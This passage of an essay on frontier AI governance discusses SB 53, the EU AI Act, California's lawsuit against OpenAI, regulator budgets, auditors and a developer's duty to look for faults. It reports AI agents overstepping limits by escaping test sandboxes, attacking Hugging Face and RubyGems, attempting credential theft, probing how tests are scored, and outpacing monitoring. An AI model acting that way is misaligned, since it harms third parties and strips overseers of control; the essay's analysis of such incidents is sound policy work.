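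To keep the burden reasonable, they would let developers report less urgent events periodically and keep commercial secrets confidential. They also warn that if a duty to report depends on a risk assessment, the law should set minimum standards for that assessment, because otherwise companies could report less by looking less carefully. SB 53's rule on internal deployment comes close to this mistake, since it requires summaries of "any assessment" without saying how thorough an assessment must be.

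OpenAI's leaders had opposed SB 1047, but after the attack they called for a stronger SB 53. Under Joseph Heath's theory, a firm in their position should do this, though supporting a stronger law in general is easier than supporting a particular amendment that would have made the firm report its own incident. Newsom's spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated", but the act's annual review covers only the definitions of a frontier developer and a frontier model. An executive order, such as Newsom's N-9-26, can direct state agencies, but the legislature would have to amend the statute to change its definition of a critical safety incident.

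### A developer accused of breaking its own rules

People disagree about how much even SB 53 requires. In May 2026, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, the document the law requires. The company promised to assess each new model for four kinds of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It would place the model in one of three tiers for each risk.

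In *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) reports that the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleges OpenAI broke the law at least three times by publishing no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, the full GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It said that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices matched the regulations.

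This reply is fairly convincing on cyber offence. OpenAI had assessed Astra under the older framework and given it the highest rating, "critical", so readers had a warning. But according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework contains no assessment of loss of control. If that is right, OpenAI can't use the older assessments to show that it kept its promise on the risk that the Hugging Face attack had made prominent. OpenAI might have assigned the missing tiers privately, but SB 53 also requires a large developer to summarise the results of its catastrophic risk assessments when it releases a model.

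The Midas Project can't take the allegation to court under SB 53, because only the attorney general can seek the penalty. If he counted each release as one violation, OpenAI could owe at most $3 million. A law that holds companies to rules they write themselves may also encourage them to promise less. OpenAI, for example, would have been harder to accuse if its framework had never mentioned tiers.

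Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

### California sues under older laws

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. He accuses them of violating the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and of creating a public nuisance, a harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people. Neither claim depends on the attack having been a critical safety incident.

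The unfair competition claim is partly about deception. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict controls and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping. If this is true, OpenAI broke even Milton Friedman's rule against deception, as Volkswagen did.

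The nuisance claim is closer to a duty beyond compliance. Bonta argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the testing's social value. This is similar to the comparison behind the filter and the containment system, except that a judge makes it instead of a regulator. The California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) makes the argument almost as an economist would describe an externality: "The public should not be forced to bear the cost of protecting themselves" from OpenAI's experiments.

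Bonta also alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose a flawed environment for testing models it knew were dangerous. According to the complaint, the company told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK notes that these incidents are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri, who said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company's steps since July included publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards.

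His point about other labs could help OpenAI if it means that no developer yet knows how to prevent such escapes, since a court may hesitate to demand what nobody can do. But if every lab had identified the problem, OpenAI had reason to expect it, which makes the attack look more foreseeable. Other labs' failures are also a poor excuse for lacking a secure sandbox. The steps OpenAI took afterwards are to its credit, but they don't settle whether its earlier precautions were adequate.

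The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money it obtained through unfair competition, and give up profits from the alleged misconduct. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force the company to install monitoring systems and secure its testing environments. The state also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. The court might count violations differently, but an order to change OpenAI's practices is likely to matter more than the penalties.

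It is uncertain whether public nuisance law applies here. In 2017, a California appeals court held three paint companies liable for a public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous, even though it had been legal to sell. But in 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused to treat Johnson & Johnson's marketing of opioids as a nuisance. OpenAI could argue that an attack on one company doesn't harm a community. California would have to convince the court that the testing endangers a considerable number of people. The court had not ruled when news of the suit appeared.

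### How much of the duty is already legal?

If California wins, the law already required developers in July to keep dangerous agents inside a secure sandbox, even though no AI statute specifically did. Negligence law may have required this too. A developer that checks its conduct only against SB 53 and the EU AI Act therefore misses part of the law. Even someone who holds the compliance view may have to accept many of the precautions that Heath would demand.

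General law has gaps too. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, told KQED that if a foreign state had done what the agents did, it would probably have violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. But that law's ban on breaking into computers requires intent, and nobody at OpenAI is known to have intended the attack. Nuisance and negligence suits can fill some of this gap, but only after someone discovers the harm and brings a case.

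Four nonprofits filed a suit on November 12 that tries to make the law require far more of developers. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) accuses Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX of having no realistic plan to prevent harm from systems they don't fully understand. It cites a series of incidents besides the Hugging Face attack, including a false report that an AI agent sent to the Philadelphia police. It also relies on executives' statements, such as Elon Musk's comparison of developing AI to "summoning the demon". LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the groups want to halt further development.

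These warnings are useful evidence that the companies knew about the danger. They are weaker evidence on whether the companies could have prevented it without stopping work, and a court may be reluctant to decide such a large question under a law about unfair business practices. Unlike Bonta, the nonprofits must also show that they lost money or property because of the practice, which the Unfair Competition Law has required of private plaintiffs since 2004. A person whom frontier AI has endangered but not yet harmed can't easily show such a loss, so she may have a strong moral complaint against a developer but no way to take it to court.

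## Is it too costly to police frontier AI?

Without its exemption for garages and dry cleaners, the US Environmental Protection Agency would have had to oversee hundreds of thousands of businesses under its hazardous waste rules. A regulator of frontier AI would have far fewer firms to oversee. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that because so few firms build these systems, the law can keep track of them "without a massive near-term boost in state capacity". The firms would also struggle to hide, since they train their models on huge numbers of scarce chips in data centres that can use as much electricity as a city. Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI wants European regulators to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as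 Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

Whether supervision is worth its cost also depends on how much harm it prevents. Suppose that inspecting a garage costs $900 for every drum of solvent it keeps out of the landfill, and that proper disposal costs an extra $200. Society then pays $1,100 to prevent $1,000 of damage, so the inspections aren't worth having. Suppose instead that supervising five AI developers costs $100 million a year, or $20 million each, and that each has a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $1 billion per developer each year. If supervision removed only a tenth of that, it would prevent $100 million of expected harm per developer, at a cost of $20 million plus whatever the developer spent on precautions.

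### What the regulators have

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models but can't compel developers to do anything. The US federal centre, until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also relies on voluntary agreements. The table compares them with three older US regulators, whose figures are approximate and date from about 2024.

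| Body | Funding | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| US federal AI centre | $10 million a year | Less than a third of AISI's |
| UK AI Security Institute | About $80 million a year | About 250, of whom 90 are technical |
| EU AI Office | €46.5 million in initial funding | Over 140, with over 40 in its safety unit |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | $940 million a year | 2,900 |
| Federal Aviation Administration, safety branch | $1.7 billion a year | Over 7,000 |
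| Food and Drug Administration | $7 billion a year | 19,000 |

The American and British budgets come from Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), and the AI Office's staff numbers from Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Associated Press' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the Commission announced another 38 posts in July 2026. That may still be too few, since the think tank Pour Demain recommends that at least 160 people should be supervising general-purpose models by 2030, as cited in Christoph's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026).

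The older agencies have far more to do. The drug regulator, for example, also covers food and medical devices. But even if the nuclear regulator spent its whole budget on the country's 94 commercial reactors, it would spend only $10 million per reactor, half the cost of supervising each developer in the example above. US law requires the nuclear regulator to recover nearly all its budget from the companies it oversees, and a drug company pays more than $4 million for the review of a new drug backed by clinical trials. An AI regulator could charge developers in the same way.

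Small budgets seem to affect results. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety documents for their mid-2026 models listed several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by the US centre. A pending bill would give the centre $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will need about $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

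### Scarce experts and unsettled science

A bigger budget wouldn't immediately produce a competent regulator. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in 2025 that the office had advertised jobs at $55,000 to $120,000 a year, while technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn seven figures. Hiring took months, and some candidates found other work while they waited. The office could also recruit only EU citizens.

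These are mostly problems with hiring rules. A hundred experts at $1 million each would cost $100 million a year, which is Obernolte's figure. AISI can pay more than the usual civil service rates and hire people of nearly any nationality for many of its technical jobs. It launched in 2023 and had grown to about 250 people by August 2025.

The lack of an agreed safety standard is harder to fix. Drug companies know which risks to look for and how to run a clinical trial. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) argues that AI has no comparable science, and that tests for dangerous behaviour are largely improvised and keep changing as the models do. Regulators also can't buy a frontier developer's training process and test it, as they can with a car, and most knowledge about these models stays inside the companies.

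Uncertainty also makes rules more expensive to enforce. An official can fairly easily check whether a developer ran a test that the law names, but checking whether its model is "safe and secure" takes expert judgment, and the developer may dispute the answer. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) nevertheless recommends starting mainly with broad principles, because detailed rules would soon be out of date and nobody yet knows which ones to write. It recommends that regulators watch developers closely, build up expertise urgently, and introduce more specific rules over time. If this is right, policing frontier AI costs the most per developer now and should get cheaper as the science improves.

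Developers can take many precautions before there is a science of AI safety. Security engineers already know a good deal about isolating networks and protecting files from theft. A regulator could use their methods to check a sandbox or the storage of a model's weights, if the developer gave the regulator's staff access.

### The cost of complying

Developers would have to pay their own costs of being supervised. In 2021, the European Commission estimated that complying with the planned AI Act would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. Those estimates concern products such as software that sorts job applications, and they are a poor guide to the costs for a frontier model.

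Suppose a developer employs 50 specialists at $1 million each to run tests for the regulator, keep records and answer questions. That $50 million would be 0.125% of revenue for a company that takes in $40 billion a year, and 10% for one that takes in $500 million, the level above which California's stricter duties apply. Compliance costs are therefore a much stronger objection for a small developer than for the leading companies.

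A developer shouldn't count the cost of its precautions as a cost of policing. If it spends $60 million on a secure environment for testing hackers' tools, only the cost of proving to the regulator that the environment is secure counts as policing.

### What a fine can do

Also only as an illustration, consider OpenAI's revenue, which news outlets reported in August 2026 was running at over $40 billion a year, an unaudited figure. For a developer that takes in $40 billion a year, California's maximum fine of $1 million for a violation equals about 13 minutes of revenue. Even if the state caught every violation, that fine alone couldn't make it worthwhile to spend more than $1 million on a precaution.

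The EU's cap of 3% of revenue would come to $1.2 billion. A fine of that size would deter the developer from leaving out a precaution to save $60 million if the chance of being caught were above 5%, since 5% of $1.2 billion is $60 million. But the Commission might impose much less than the cap. The table shows the chance of detection at which the expected fine equals the saving.

| Cost of the precaution | If the fine is $1.2 billion | If the fine is $120 million |
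|---|---|---|
| $6 million | 0.5% | 5% |
| $60 million | 5% | 50% |
| $500 million | 42% | No chance is high enough |

The cap also depends on the previous financial year's revenue, so fast-growing companies face lower maximum fines relative to their current size. If the developer took in only $20 billion that year, the cap would be $600 million, and the chance of detection would have to be 10% to deter it from skipping the $60 million precaution.

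The same 3% cap applies if a developer refuses to answer the AI Office's questions or gives misleading answers. So if an honest answer would expose a developer to a $1.2 billion fine, it can't count on a smaller one by saying nothing.

In addition to any fine, the AI Office can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, as Christoph explains. If Europe brings in a fifth of the developer's revenue, three months off the European market would cost it $2 billion in sales. Perhaps half of that would have gone on computing power and other expenses, leaving a loss of $1 billion. With the maximum fine added, the developer would lose $2.2 billion. That would be enough to deter it from skipping the $60 million precaution if the chance of being caught were above 2.7%.

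In the United States, a court order to stop unsafe testing could cost a developer far more than California's fine. Damages and lost customers would add to that cost, though people usually sue or cancel their subscriptions only after they learn that something has gone wrong.

This is a serious limitation when the harm is catastrophic. If nobody notices the missing precaution until it causes a disaster, the chance of being caught is no higher than the chance of the disaster. If that chance is 0.1% a year, the expected annual fine is at most $1.2 million. The state can't solve this by raising the fine without limit, because no company could pay for the worst disasters and no fine can reverse deaths. Somebody has to find the omission before it does harm, which is why enforcement depends heavily on scarce experts.

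### Licensed private auditors

Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed having private companies do much of this work. The government would set an outcome, such as that a model must not make it easier for terrorists to build a biological weapon than existing tools do. It would then license several private regulators to turn that outcome into tests and requirements. Each developer would choose and pay one of these regulators. The government would supervise the regulators, which would have to keep showing that their methods achieved the outcome.

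Private regulators could pay market salaries and change their tests without waiting for a legislature. The state would need far fewer experts, but society might not save much, because developers would pay for the expertise instead of taxpayers.

The greater danger is that developers will choose lenient auditors. In Gujarat, India, certain factories had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, describes an experiment with this system. Under the existing rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, while independent measurements put the figure at 59%. For another group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported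 much more honestly, and the factories reduced their pollution.

An AI regulator could copy these changes cheaply by collecting a fee from every developer and assigning the auditors itself. This would remove some of the competition that Hadfield wants, but auditors would have less reason to please the companies they inspect. Audits would be harder to recheck than in Gujarat, where a second air sample could expose a false reading, because no measurement of how dangerous a model is would be as reliable. So audits would probably work better for checking computer security, or whether a developer ran the tests it promised, than for judging whether its model is safe overall.

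Ball proposes a voluntary version in which developers that met a private body's standards would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. This protection gives developers a reason to take part, but it also removes a financial penalty for misuse. A developer that expected to pay $100 million in damages could buy a certificate for $20 million and save $80 million, even if the auditor required no new precautions. Ball includes safeguards against auditors competing by lowering their standards. These would have to work well, because a lax certificate would leave victims of misuse worse off than if there were no auditor.

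The draft Great American AI Act would have the US centre license auditors. According to Transformer, frontier developers would need an auditor but wouldn't have to follow its recommendations. This system would be cheap to administer, but a developer could release a model despite its auditor's warning.

### Unaffordable or unbuilt?

If a disaster would cost $1 trillion, an AI regulator as expensive as the US nuclear regulator would pay for itself by reducing the yearly chance of that disaster by about 0.1 percentage points, not counting what developers spend. Obernolte's $100 million budget would require a reduction of only 0.01 points. Someone who thinks frontier AI poses almost no catastrophic risk might still object to the expense, but anyone who takes the risk seriously would find it hard to call the total cost of supervision prohibitive.

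Political choices are a major cause of the gaps in enforcement. In April 2026, the White House removed the US centre's new director after four days, and in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. In Europe, worries about competitiveness have slowed the AI Act's implementation, according to a New York Times article summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The AI Office sent its first formal questions to developers in late August, a few weeks after it gained the power to fine them. But the Act's most demanding duties still rely on developers' self-reporting, and an open letter described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) asks the EU to build the capacity to check it.

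Basic precautions, such as secure testing and honest reporting, therefore go unenforced mostly because the means of enforcing them haven't been built, not because they would cost too much. I doubt the same is true of a rule that every model must be safe enough, because there is currently no reliable way to test for that at any price. Researchers may find one, or models may keep changing faster than the tests.

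A developer owes the same precautions whether the state couldn't afford an inspector or neglected to hire one, because an insecure sandbox endangers the same people either way. If nobody knows how to make a model safe, its developer can't owe outsiders that safety, but it still has to use what it knows, which is usually more than the regulator knows.

The distinction does affect what else a developer owes. If policing were inherently too costly, asking the company to support it would be pointless. If the regulator merely hasn't been built, Heath's rule against opposing corrective regulation applies, and fighting the regulator's budget would break it. By August 2026, OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the US centre more money, as the rule would recommend.

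Developers can also make supervision cheaper by keeping good records, paying fees and letting staff spend a year or two in government. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has said that the US centre should recruit talented people for such "tours of duty". The centre would have to keep these recruits away from their old employers' models. But a company that pays seven-figure salaries to the people a regulator needs is badly placed to cite the regulator's lack of experts as a reason to take less care.

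## Can outsiders see what happens in training and internal use?

A well-funded regulator of frontier AI would still have to find out what developers do. Data centres are the easiest part to observe. One with 100,000 AI chips, each needing 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the servers and cooling, would draw 140 megawatts. Someone who knows the power draw and the type of chip can estimate the site's computing capacity. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the cluster could reach 10²⁶ operations, California's threshold for a frontier model, in about 29 days.

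But an outsider can't tell whether it did. During that month, the chips could have trained one large model, run a thousand small experiments or answered customers' questions. The electricity bill also won't show what tasks a model trained on, or whether it had internet access during training.

| Stage | What outsiders can usually see | What they usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Data centres, power use, large purchases of chips | The purpose of a run, the model's tasks, its access to other computers |
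| Internal deployment | Published policies | Which models staff use, what those models may do, who monitors them |
| Release | The model's behaviour, published safety documents | Tests that the developer skipped or kept private |

Outsiders may not even know whether SB 53 covers a particular model. The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, notes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that public data doesn't confirm whether the unreleased model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was above SB 53's computing threshold.

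The models that outsiders see least may also be the most dangerous. Arnold and Llerena expect the models that developers use internally to be usually more capable than public ones, and sometimes to have fewer safeguards. Both were true in the Hugging Face case, though OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes it as routine testing.

Stix, Pistillo, Sastry and colleagues (2025) wrote in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that internal deployment appeared to be ungoverned. They feared a company might let an unreliable model do much of its AI research and lose control of the model before anyone outside knew it existed. They wrote before SB 53 became law and relied on hypothetical scenarios, because companies had published little about how they used their own models.

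### Checking what the chips are doing

In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposes a way to verify how developers use their chips. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights they hold, and developers would keep records of their training runs. Inspectors would then check whether the records account for the snapshots. Governments would also have to track chip sales, so that nobody could build a large cluster that inspectors didn't know about.

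Inspectors could often detect a large undeclared run by checking a random sample of chips. Suppose a developer uses 2% of its chips for such a run, and inspectors choose 100 chips at random. The chance that at least one of them belongs to the run is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. If the run needs only 0.1% of the chips, the chance falls to about 10%. Sampling would also miss many dangerous decisions, since giving an existing model access to the company's network, for example, takes almost no computing power.

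In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues (2025) consider how countries could check one another's large-scale AI work. They identify six largely independent approaches, including security features built into chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and whistleblower programmes. They warn that many of the technologies don't exist yet or haven't been tested against serious attempts to defeat them. A regulator inspecting a company in its own country has an easier job than rival states do, because the law can require the company to give it access. But the regulator would still need people to judge the safeguards.

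### Who attacked RubyGems?

RubyGems is a public registry of software for the Ruby programming language. On May 11 and 12, 2026, unknown accounts submitted more than 2,000 packages to it. RubyGems stopped accepting new users for four days and removed more than 500 malicious packages.

The victim noticed the attack immediately, but the attacker's identity was still unknown when The Hacker News published *RubyGems Suspends New Signups After Hundreds of Malicious Packages Are Uploaded* (2026). The purpose was also unclear. The security company Socket found that the packages were collecting calendars and agendas that three London councils already published. It suggested that the attack might be spam, an experimental worm, a badly behaved data collector or a deliberate test of the registry.

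Four months later, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026) traced the packages to OpenAI in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*. Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names, and fifteen listed it as their author. The packages also fetched information in much the same way as a group of OpenAI agents that had turned a German wiki into a message board.

OpenAI confirmed that its agents were involved. According to The Standard's *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say*, the company said the agents had apparently used RubyGems to reach public information during a training run, and described their tasks as benign. The researchers also found that the agents had tried to steal users' credentials, but OpenAI said it couldn't confirm this. RubyGems found no evidence that any theft had succeeded, and couldn't determine for itself whether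 AI agents had made the packages.

Kitts and colleagues worked from the public packages and couldn't read the agents' recorded reasoning, which OpenAI keeps, so they didn't know why the agents had behaved this way. They were also lucky to have so much evidence. An attacker that chose random names would have left fewer clues, and the researchers could make the comparison with the wiki only because they had helped to expose that incident a week earlier.

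### Missing precautions and missing culprits

Outsiders may not know whether a developer has taken a precaution, such as cutting a training environment off from the internet. They may also see damage without knowing whose model caused it. In the RubyGems case, outsiders knew neither for four months.

Both kinds of ignorance reduce the expected penalty. Suppose victims notice 80% of intrusions, investigators trace 25% of those to a developer, and a regulator can prove a missing precaution in 50% of the traced cases. The chance of a penalty is then 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.5, or 10%. If investigators could trace every intrusion that victims noticed, the chance would rise to 40%. A regulator who inspected the training environment beforehand could find the missing precaution without waiting for a victim.

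When nobody knows whose model did the damage, the developer may have the only records that could show whose it was. Telling the victim takes little effort and can prevent further harm. According to Willison (2026), a software developer who blogged about the incident, RubyGems did not fix the flaw that the agents had tried to use until more than two months after the attack. If OpenAI had known about the attempt in May and told RubyGems, RubyGems might have fixed the flaw much sooner. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* quotes the researchers as saying that, as they understand it, OpenAI never told RubyGems it was responsible.

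A developer that knows its agents have attacked someone has a duty to tell the victim, even if no law requires it. Competition is a weak excuse for silence, because warning the victim doesn't require the developer to slow its work. Fear of a lawsuit doesn't justify silence either, because the developer isn't entitled to keep victims ignorant to avoid compensating them for damage it has done.

### What regulators hear

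On September 18, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that, according to a European Commission spokesperson, OpenAI had not filed a formal incident report about RubyGems. The EU AI Office knew about the incident by then, but independent researchers had revealed it.

This doesn't prove that OpenAI broke the law, because it is unclear how serious an incident must be and when the reporting duty covers an unreleased model. OpenAI did report the Hugging Face attack. Commission officials also said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about incidents that summer before they became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. So the companies don't hide everything they can. (Accounts of the German wiki conflict. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson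 who confirmed receiving an incident report from OpenAI, while Euractiv says the company didn't report that incident.)

The AI Office can also ask questions. In October, it emerged that the office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews. Such requests are useful when officials already suspect something. In June, the office could not have asked OpenAI about RubyGems without knowing that OpenAI's agents might be involved.

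The regular summaries about internal use that developers send to California are of limited help because, as LawAI notes, they cover only the assessments a developer chooses to make. If one company spends $5 million looking for dangerous behaviour and finds three examples, while another spends $50,000 and finds none, the state might receive a more worrying summary from the more careful company. LawAI adds that SB 53 doesn't authorise the Office of Emergency Services to require a technical investigation after an incident.

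LawAI would replace the summaries with quarterly reports that must cover every category of catastrophic risk, including risks from internal deployment. It would also make developers preserve evidence of an incident for five years and let the state compel records and testimony. These changes would help reveal facts that someone at the company had recorded. A developer could still write a thin report about a risk it had barely examined, though the state could then ask how it reached its conclusions.

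### Insiders, investigators and victims

Employees can reveal details of training and internal use that satellite images can't show. In June 2024, a group of current and former AI company staff, mostly from OpenAI, published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections weren't enough because those protections focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried them weren't yet covered by any law. An employee who reports that a firm lacks a safeguard no statute requires may therefore have no protection, even though such cases are where a duty beyond compliance matters most.

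SB 53 partly solves this problem. It protects staff who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, whether or not the company has broken a law. Large developers must also give these staff an anonymous way to report concerns internally. But the protection applies only to people whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who saw agents leaving a test environment might not qualify. The act protects reports to the authorities and to certain people inside the company, but not reports to journalists.

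Whistleblowers can report only what they know. If thousands of agents work overnight during a training run, their logs may record an attack that no employee knows about.

Outside investigators can fill some of that gap if a developer lets them read the logs. For its August 2026 report on the Hugging Face attack, METR examined the agents' reasoning as well as their actions, and concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. The RubyGems researchers couldn't answer this kind of question about motive. METR's work shows that a developer can share sensitive records without publishing them all. But such an investigation depends on the company's consent, and a company with something worse to hide has more reason to refuse.

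Voluntary openness also puts companies at a disadvantage, because, as Arnold and Llerena point out, those that offer information will face more scrutiny than those that don't cooperate. In July, they listed questions about the Hugging Face attack that outsiders couldn't yet answer, including whether earlier incidents should have warned OpenAI. The RubyGems attack was one such incident, but the public didn't learn of OpenAI's part in it until September.

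Victims sometimes detect an attack before the developer does, as Hugging Face did. Scientific American reported that Hugging Face still didn't know which model the agents used when it announced the break-in. According to Willison's timeline, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the same day to ask whether OpenAI itself had been affected. OpenAI took several more days to discover that the attackers were its own agents.

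Hugging Face employs security specialists, but a small website may have nobody who can investigate thousands of strange edits. On the German wiki, researchers counted 14,666 changes by 3,103 agents between May 11 and July 2, according to ABC Color. OpenAI's role became public only in September. Relying on victims to catch developers therefore leaves the most vulnerable victims with the least protection.

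Government testers, such as those at the UK AI Security Institute, can examine a model directly before its release and might find that it can break out of a sandbox. That finding is valuable, but they still wouldn't know whether the developer's own sandbox is secure or whether anyone reads the alerts. To learn that, they would need access to the company as well as the model.

### What the developer could have known

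Developers know about some incidents that outsiders can't see. California's lawsuit cites 80 or more losses of control, a figure that came from OpenAI's own account, whereas outsiders had exposed only a handful. Many of the others may have been minor, but the public record is probably a poor guide to how often such incidents happen.

Developers can also miss incidents, so even an honest one may fail to report them. The Associated Press reports, citing California's complaint, that in October OpenAI disclosed gaps in its monitoring of agents it used internally. A month later, the company published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

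Willison saw two explanations for OpenAI's silence about RubyGems and thought both were bad. Either the company still couldn't find the attack in its logs after the Hugging Face and wiki incidents, or it knew about the attack and decided not to say anything. A third possibility is that the company was able to find the attack but hadn't searched the right logs.

If OpenAI knew about the attack, it should have warned RubyGems. If it didn't know but could have found out with reasonable effort, it was at fault for not looking. If no reasonable search would have revealed the attack, OpenAI can't be blamed for failing to report it, though it may still deserve blame for letting the agents reach the internet without adequate supervision. The public evidence doesn't show which of these cases is true.

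Other dangers are hidden from everyone. Even with every log, every test result and a copy of the weights, a regulator couldn't prove that a model that behaved well in tests would behave well in a new situation. This is a limit of the science, so more disclosure won't remove it. It gives the developer an excuse for failing to prevent a particular harm that nobody could have discovered.

That excuse covers less than it seems to, because a developer usually knows that its tests are unreliable. A developer that is uncertain how a model will behave has reason to use containment that works for many possible behaviours. It can keep an agent off the internet without predicting what the agent would do there, just as a chemist knows to keep an unfamiliar compound sealed before she knows what it will do.

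### Must it look?

Suppose a search for faults costs *K* and has a probability *π* of finding one. Fixing that fault would cost *C* and prevent expected harm *B*. The developer should search if

*π(B − C) > K*

Suppose that reviewing a year of training logs costs $2 million and has a 5% chance of revealing a fault. The fault would do $100 million of expected harm to outsiders if left alone, and fixing it would cost $10 million. The review is worth 0.05 × $90 million, or $4.5 million, so the developer should carry it out.

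The company may be financially better off not looking. If it expected to pay for only $5 million of that harm, it wouldn't spend $10 million on the repair, so finding the fault would be worth nothing to it. It could even lose money if the discovery obliged it to file a report that led to a fine. A firm can therefore profit from not knowing about a fault, as a factory can profit from emitting smoke, by leaving other people to bear the harm. The firm's duty not to impose that harm includes a duty to look for faults that could cause it.

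How hard a firm must look for faults depends on what it already knows. When OpenAI learned in July that its agents had escaped from one environment, it had more reason to think they had escaped from others. If that raised *π* from 5% to 30%, the review would be worth $27 million. The developer may stop once earlier searches have reduced the chance of finding another such fault to 2%, because another $2 million review would then save only $1.8 million on average.

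Lawmakers could apply this reasoning to a legal duty to search without requiring the regulator to estimate every probability. LawAI proposes that California require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that they can't benefit from "willful blindness". It also suggests that European regulators could be more lenient with companies that report incidents, as aviation regulators are. The two ideas work best together, because companies punished only for what they found would have a reason to find less. But leniency from a regulator shouldn't cancel a victim's claim to compensation.

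OpenAI has accepted some of this responsibility. After the researchers published their findings about RubyGems, the company said it would continue to investigate as part of a broader review of agents' activity in training and evaluation. Euractiv reported that, days later, OpenAI disclosed more cases of unexpected behaviour and announced an internal framework for reporting incidents faster. These are the right steps, although outsiders can't easily judge how thorough the review is.

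Privacy can be a good reason for a developer not to search everything, since reading all its customers' conversations to catch a few criminals would itself do harm. But the agents in a training run or an internal test have no such claim to privacy, and reading their logs usually doesn't intrude on any customer. The privacy objection is therefore weakest in training and internal testing, where outsiders see the least.

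## What do AI firms owe for harm across borders?

A developer may find in its logs that an agent has attacked someone in another country, whose police can't easily seize the developer's records or question its staff. The best-known statement of what a firm owes in such a case is the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the political scientist John Ruggie spent six years preparing and the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. They give states a duty to protect people from abuse by companies, and give companies their own responsibility to respect human rights.

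According to the official commentary, the companies' responsibility exists whether or not a state is able and willing to meet its own obligations, and "over and above compliance with national laws and regulations protecting human rights". It is in effect a duty beyond legal compliance.

### What the UN and the OECD expect

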